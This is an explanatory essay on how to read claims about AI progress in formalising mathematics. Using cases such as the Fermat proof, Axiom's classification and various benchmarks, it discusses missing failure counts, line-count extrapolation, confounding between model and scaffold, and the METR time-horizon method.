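After a single successful formalisation, people often make much broader claims about AI. Four claims are easy to confuse, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| An AI system did this once. | Code that compiles, states the right theorem and passes Comparator |
| The same system can do it again. | Several fresh runs on similar theorems, with every failure counted |
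| AI systems in general can do such tasks. | Success rates for several systems on theorems that somebody chose in advance |
| The ability is growing at a stated rate. | The same test at several dates, with the same budget and equally hard theorems |

The Fermat proof is good evidence that a system did this once, because Buzzard compiled the code and ran Comparator on it. It is much weaker evidence that the system could do it again, because even a system that succeeds on only 5% of such theorems would succeed at its first attempt one time in 20. Ten successes in ten attempts would be far more convincing, because a system with a 74% success rate would manage that only about one time in 20.

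Anthropic has published the whole proof, so new agents could copy it and future models may see it in training. A better test of whether the system can repeat this success would use another theorem of similar size.

### Does AI's ability double every six weeks?

In September 2025, Math Inc. announced that Gauss had formalised the strong prime number theorem. According to Math Inc's *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization* (2025), the work took three weeks and produced about 25,000 lines, with over 1,000 theorems and definitions. In October 2026, Axiom announced its 43.1 million lines for the classification of finite simple groups. The growth between the two is easy to calculate:

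> 43.1 million ÷ 25,000 = 1,724, or about 10.75 doublings
>
> about 410 days ÷ 10.75 = about 38 days per doubling

The arithmetic behind a doubling every five to six weeks is correct, but it doesn't measure AI's ability to formalise mathematics. At that rate, a single project would reach 10 billion lines, Lichtman's estimate for all known mathematics, around August 2027.

Both runs took between three and four weeks, so almost all the growth is in lines per day, from about 1,200 to 1.8 million. A company can raise that rate by running more agents. Neither company appears to have published its token count, but if Axiom used 50 times as much computation, that alone could account for 5.6 of the 10.75 doublings.

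The projects also had different starting points. Gauss had a human-written blueprint. Axiom had 31 contributors and about 1.2 million lines of code from an earlier project, 48 times as much as Gauss wrote in total.

The choice of theorem matters even more. A system can set a record for length only if somebody gives it a theorem that needs a very long proof. If Axiom ran the same system on the strong prime number theorem, it might write only a few tens of thousands of lines, and judged by length, its ability would seem to have fallen back to Gauss's level.

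Line count is also a poor measure of difficulty. For the unit distance problem, proving two background results instead of assuming them doubled the line count five times, equivalent to more than six months of the supposed trend, even though the new argument was the same. By this measure, Math Inc.'s shortening of its sphere-packing code would count as a loss of ability.

Finally, the calculation uses only records, so it leaves out Axiom's much shorter Stacks Project, released about a week after the classification. Even among large projects, the rate depends on which ones you pick:

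| From | To | Doublings | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology textbook, January 2026 (130,000 lines) | Tsinghua's four theorems, 2 August (994,000) | 2.9 | about 10 weeks |
| Tsinghua's four theorems, 2 August (994,000) | Fermat's Last Theorem, 17 August (13.4 million) | 3.8 | 4 days |

Anthropic finished a much bigger project than Tsinghua's, but that doesn't mean AI became 13 times better at mathematics in the first half of August.

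Even a company that builds these systems can misjudge how fast formal code will grow. In 2025 Math Inc aimed to increase the total amount of formal code 100- to 1,000-fold within 12 months. Mathlib alone had about 2 million lines, so the aim required at least 200 million. A year later, the largest finished project was the Fermat proof, with 13.4 million lines. Unless a huge amount of code was unpublished, the company missed its aim by a wide margin.

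### Counting the failures

OpenAI's October 2026 release had solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The success rate was therefore about 9%, and lower for complete solutions. Someone who saw only the papers might think that the model could solve most problems.

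The model solved 372 of 4,000 research problems, or about 9%. Solving even a few per cent is remarkable, but a mathematician who brings the model a similar problem should expect it to fail about nine times in ten. That failure rate can't be calculated from the successes without knowing the number of attempts.

A success can look more typical than it is if we don't know the number of attempts. For example, a company that tries 20 theorems, with an independent 10% chance of success on each, has an 88% chance of getting at least one success to announce.

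Some researchers report how many problems they tried as well as how many they solved. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an agent writing Lean proofs resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, or 2.5%. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, or 9%. The Erdős problems cost a few hundred dollars each. If that is the average across all 353 attempted, each solution cost about 39 times as much, or roughly $10,000.

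Formalising a known proof should succeed far more often than solving an open problem. Rammal and colleagues formalised 71% of their textbook statements with AutoformBot, but 99% of the statements in real analysis. If they had published only the real analysis book, the system would have looked almost perfect.

#### The missing denominator for large runs

Calculating a developer's success rate on large formalisations requires knowing how many theorems it set out to formalise and how many attempts it made at each. Anthropic says that "a number of" initial attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed, but doesn't say how many, or whether it tried other large theorems. Searches turned up no list of unsuccessful projects from Axiom, OpenAI or Math Inc.

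Chen and colleagues describe five smaller projects that people completed on Prove2Me, four of them between mid-June and the end of July 2026, but they don't report how many projects people started in that time.

The counts of intermediate theorems don't give a success rate. The Fermat agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,511 of them, or 97%, but both counts leave out statements that turned out to be false or that the agents gave up on.

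Still, a proof of this size is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. The final theorem needed all 29,511 intermediate theorems, across several areas of mathematics. These were not independent tests, because the agents could retry a failed step or find another route. But the run is strong evidence that the system could do this kind of work reliably for 11 days. The unknown number of attempts matters more for predicting how it would do on a different theorem.

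### Was it the model or the scaffold?

Anthropic's early attempts on Fermat's Last Theorem failed, and the attempt with the Prove2Me platform succeeded. Anthropic's post doesn't say which model the failed attempts used. The Next Web concludes that the platform made the difference, describing the attempts as "Same agents, same weights, failure and then success", but it is assuming that the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were the same.

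According to Anthropic's timeline, the successful run also used a new harness (another word for a scaffold) based on Prove2Me. The final proof includes code from the failed attempts, and the staff had seen what went wrong in them. The budget may have been larger too. When several possible causes change together, they are confounded, and the result alone can't show how much each contributed.

If the main problem was coordination, a good platform may bring one large improvement that other groups can copy without a better model. If the model mattered more, further gains may depend on the next model.

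Researchers can separate causes with an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system and keeps everything else the same. For the Fermat attempts, this would mean testing an old and a new model with an old and a new scaffold. The success rates might look like these invented ones:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 20% |
| New model | 30% | 80% |

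If both the model and the scaffold change between two attempts, an observer sees only the overall change in success rate, say from 10% to 80%. In this example, the new scaffold adds 10 percentage points with the old model and 50 with the new one. No single figure describes how much of the improvement came from the scaffold, because the model and scaffold each make the other more useful.

A fair ablation, like a fair comparison with people, would start every run with the same formal statement, source text and library. It would also fix the number of tokens and agents, and the instructions that people may give during the run. Each configuration would need several runs, since the same system can succeed on one and fail on the next.

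#### What smaller ablations found

Rammal and colleagues ran an ablation of AutoformBot on the 39 target statements from Stanley's combinatorics textbook. They kept the model the same and removed one part of the scaffold at a time. Each version could use 600 million tokens:

| Version | Targets completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 77% |
| Without the agent that revises the overall plan | 64% |
| Without the agent that learns from failed tasks | 57% |
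| Without the checks on each target after merging | 51% |

The scaffold made a difference. So did the model, since with the same scaffold Gemini 3.1 Pro completed half as many targets as Claude Opus 4.6.

The exact differences are less certain. One target is worth 2.6 percentage points, so the bottom two versions are only about two targets apart. Each percentage also appears to come from a single run. The ranking depends on the token budget too. Until about 100 million tokens, the version that couldn't revise its plan did better than the full system, but then it stopped making progress on the harder targets.

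A complicated scaffold may matter less on other tasks. Chaudhuri reports that a basic agent, which alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean, solved the same Erdős problems as the more capable agent, though it cost more on the hardest ones. Similarly, in LeanFlow's tests, the weaker model needed the full scaffold to finish, while for the stronger one the scaffold mostly saved tokens.

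### Successes by other teams and individuals

Fermat's Last Theorem is now one of several large successes. Within about 14 months, organisations using different scaffolds formalised major results in several fields: Anthropic in number theory, Tsinghua and Axiom in group theory, Axiom in algebraic geometry, and OpenAI in discrete geometry. Math Inc. also completed the formal proof of sphere packing. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) describes that work as a collaboration between mathematicians and AI tools.

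People with ordinary subscriptions have also succeeded, as in the three-day Vinogradov run. The projects on Prove2Me were larger than most human formalisations:

| Project | Lines | Agents | Days | Subscription cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matrix completion (paper) | 81,000 | 9 | 16 | $600 |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem (complexity theory) | 55,000 | 3 | 8 | $400 |
| Bandit algorithms (textbook) | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400 |
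| Linear optimisation (textbook) | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200 |

#### Researchers who formalised their own papers

Mitchell Taylor, a mathematician, took about ten hours of Lean classes in autumn 2025 and thinks he was probably the worst student in the course. In February 2026 a colleague suggested using language models to formalise their research, and within a month they had formalised two joint papers in Lean. Taylor reports that more than a dozen mathematicians in his community have since verified papers of their own. One of his collaborators had never used Lean before March and has now produced several million lines.

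A programming-languages student at the University of Washington, who had little experience with proof assistants, had a harder time. UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* describes how the student asked Claude Opus 4.7 to formalise eight theorems about rounding numbers. After half a working day, the agent had written almost 2,000 lines. It had proved four theorems as stated and one with a small change. It had added assumptions to another two and had not proved the remaining one.

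The student noticed the added assumptions and asked the agent to remove them. The agent eventually found counterexamples, which showed that the paper's definition of one kind of rounding was incomplete and that a theorem needed an extra restriction. Finishing all eight theorems took nearly two working days, over 5,000 lines and more than a third of the student's weekly token limit. The student mainly checked the statements and told the agent to keep going.

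#### How much these successes prove

These results are good evidence that current AI systems can formalise a wide range of known mathematics, provided the written proof is careful and people check the statements. One lucky run or one company's secret method would be very unlikely to explain all of them.

Accounts of successful formalisations don't provide a success rate, because people rarely write about the papers they failed to formalise. Taylor doesn't report how many colleagues tried and gave up. The Washington account is unusually informative because it describes the stalls as well as the finished proof, but it covers only one paper.

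The successes are also less independent than they look. The Lean projects all build on Mathlib, many use the same few commercial models, and the Fermat and Vinogradov projects both used Prove2Me. Axiom's classification probably started from Tsinghua's code.

Taylor writes that formalising a paper was "far from trivial" in February and that the code was extremely poor, but that both had improved greatly by November. This supports a clear upward trend, but not an estimate of its rate, because models, scaffolds and his own skill all changed in those nine months.

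### Choosing the targets in advance

A developer can't pick only its successes if somebody else has already chosen the theorems. An early example is Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 theorems to formalise, which is about 20 years old. Fermat's Last Theorem was the last one left, according to Xena, so Anthropic didn't invent a convenient target. But the list measures what people and machines have achieved together over two decades, and it can't measure further progress now that every theorem on it has a formal proof.

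In August 2026 Buzzard's team published a newer set of targets, the Annals Challenge. It contains Lean statements of 50 theorems from 2020s papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most prestigious journals. According to Xena's *The Annals Challenge*, the team also added many of the necessary definitions to Mathlib. Renaissance Philanthropy funds the wider project, and its *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements* describes the project as a source of clear targets for AI systems.

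The 50 theorems come from many fields, experts wrote their statements, and all have published proofs. If a developer reported its results for all 50, readers could calculate its success rate.

The 50 theorems represent about a fifth of the papers in the *Annals* since 2020. Theorems that are easier to state in Lean were more likely to be included, so the 50 are not a random sample of modern mathematics. Xena gives Fukaya categories, which come from geometry, as an example of objects that make other papers' theorems hard to state. A system might prove all 50 and still struggle in fields whose basic definitions are missing from Lean.

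Fifty theorems also give only a rough success rate. If a system proved 25 of them, its true rate on similar theorems could plausibly be from 37% to 63%. The statements are public too, so developers can practise on them and later models can learn from published solutions.

Some of the theorems already have AI proofs. On Lean's AI formalisation leaderboard, AxiomProver has solved at least nine problems whose labels begin with "annals", including one on multiplying large integers quickly. The challenge could still help measure a trend if the team added new papers regularly and developers tried each batch once, with a fixed budget, before anyone published solutions.

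### What current benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing systems. Recent scores are high:

| Benchmark | Date | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's leaderboard, best system (Seed Prover) | June 2026 | 45 of about 112 | 40% |
| Lean's leaderboard, best system (AxiomProver) | autumn 2026 | 264 of about 304 | 87% |
| PutnamBench, Aleph | January 2026 | 668 of 672 | 99% |
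| AutoformBot's 26 textbooks | May 2026 | 2,855 of 4,007 | 71% |

Lean's leaderboard is the closest to formalising research. Most of its problems are hard theorems with known proofs, and the organisers hoped that public models would be unable to solve most of them at launch. AxiomProver has since solved problems such as the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets containing a line segment in every direction. Its high score so soon after launch is some of the best evidence that AI formalisation improved quickly in 2026.

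The change in the table's totals still isn't a growth rate. The totals come from an unlabelled counter on the site, and the set of problems nearly tripled between the two dates. Developers choose their own budgets and can keep trying. The project's description, lean-eval, explains that the public log records only successes and that a solved problem stays solved even if a later submission fails, so a score can't fall.

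The choice of problems also affects the trend. The organisers usually dropped a problem if a single query to Aristotle, an existing AI system, could solve it. This kept the benchmark hard, but it lowered the early scores and made the later rise look steeper.

#### The effect of the budget

PutnamBench's competition problems test proving rather than translating a long text. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports that the company's system solved 637 of the 672 problems in runs limited to $100 and then $300 per problem. A later version of the company's page reports that the system then solved 31 of the remaining 35 with a limit of $1,000.

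The score rose from 95% to 99%, but at least part of the gain came from spending more on the hardest problems. Across the three runs, Aleph also corrected errors in 27 of the formal statements, or 4% of the benchmark. A system that works only from a faulty statement might fail because of the error, or succeed because the error makes the statement too easy.

Some newer benchmarks avoid particular weaknesses. ProofBench keeps its 100 test problems private and allows up to 40 turns for each, according to Epoch AI. Keeping the problems private makes it harder to train on the answers, and the cap on turns limits the effort, though turns can vary greatly in length. Cao, Qiu and colleagues warn in *Live Lean Triathlon* that systems quickly reach the top scores on existing benchmarks. Their own benchmark has 110 statements, from undergraduate to research level, and accounts for how much mathematical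 guidance a system receives.

### Measuring success by the length of the task

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published a method in 2025 that could give a more meaningful rate of growth. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. METR found that the horizon for mainly software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

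The method fits a curve that can be written like this:

> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls on longer tasks. If a formalisation system had a horizon of 40 hours and b were 1, its chances would be:

| Time an expert needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 80% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 160 hours | 20% |
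| 1,600 hours | 2% |

If next year's system had a horizon of 160 hours on the same tasks with the same budget, the horizon would have doubled twice, or once every six months. Unlike a record line count, the horizon takes failures into account and does not grow just because somebody picked a bigger theorem.

The example also shows why one large success can mislead. The system has a 2% chance of succeeding on a 1,600-hour theorem, so a company that tried enough theorems of that size would probably have a success to announce, even though the system's horizon would still be only 40 hours.

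#### Limits of the method

The time horizon depends on the tasks, so METR's seven-month doubling time for software can't be applied to formalisation. A 50% chance of success is also too low for many uses. In the example, someone who needed 80% reliability could trust the system only with tasks of up to 10 hours. Benchmark tasks also tend to be tidier than real work, which includes choosing good definitions.

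The biggest problem for formalisation is the shortage of recorded human hours. Long tasks are expensive to time in any field, so the estimates are least precise for the strongest models.

Testers would also have to use the same version of Mathlib each year, or time people again, to avoid counting the library's growth as an improvement in AI.

### A test that researchers could afford

A useful trial could be smaller than the Fermat run. Suppose an independent group chose 20 theorems, published the list before starting, and tested two models with two scaffolds. Running each model and scaffold combination three times on every theorem would take 240 runs. At $400 per run, the average subscription cost of the four Prove2Me projects above, the trial would cost $96,000, less than a third of the list price of the Fermat run's output tokens.

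Pay-by-token prices could make a trial of twenty theorems much more expensive, and timing people on the same theorems would add to the cost. Twenty theorems would also be too few to measure a success rate precisely. But the group running the trial could publish every failure, compare the models and scaffolds directly, and repeat the trial a year later with the same budget and new theorems of similar length.
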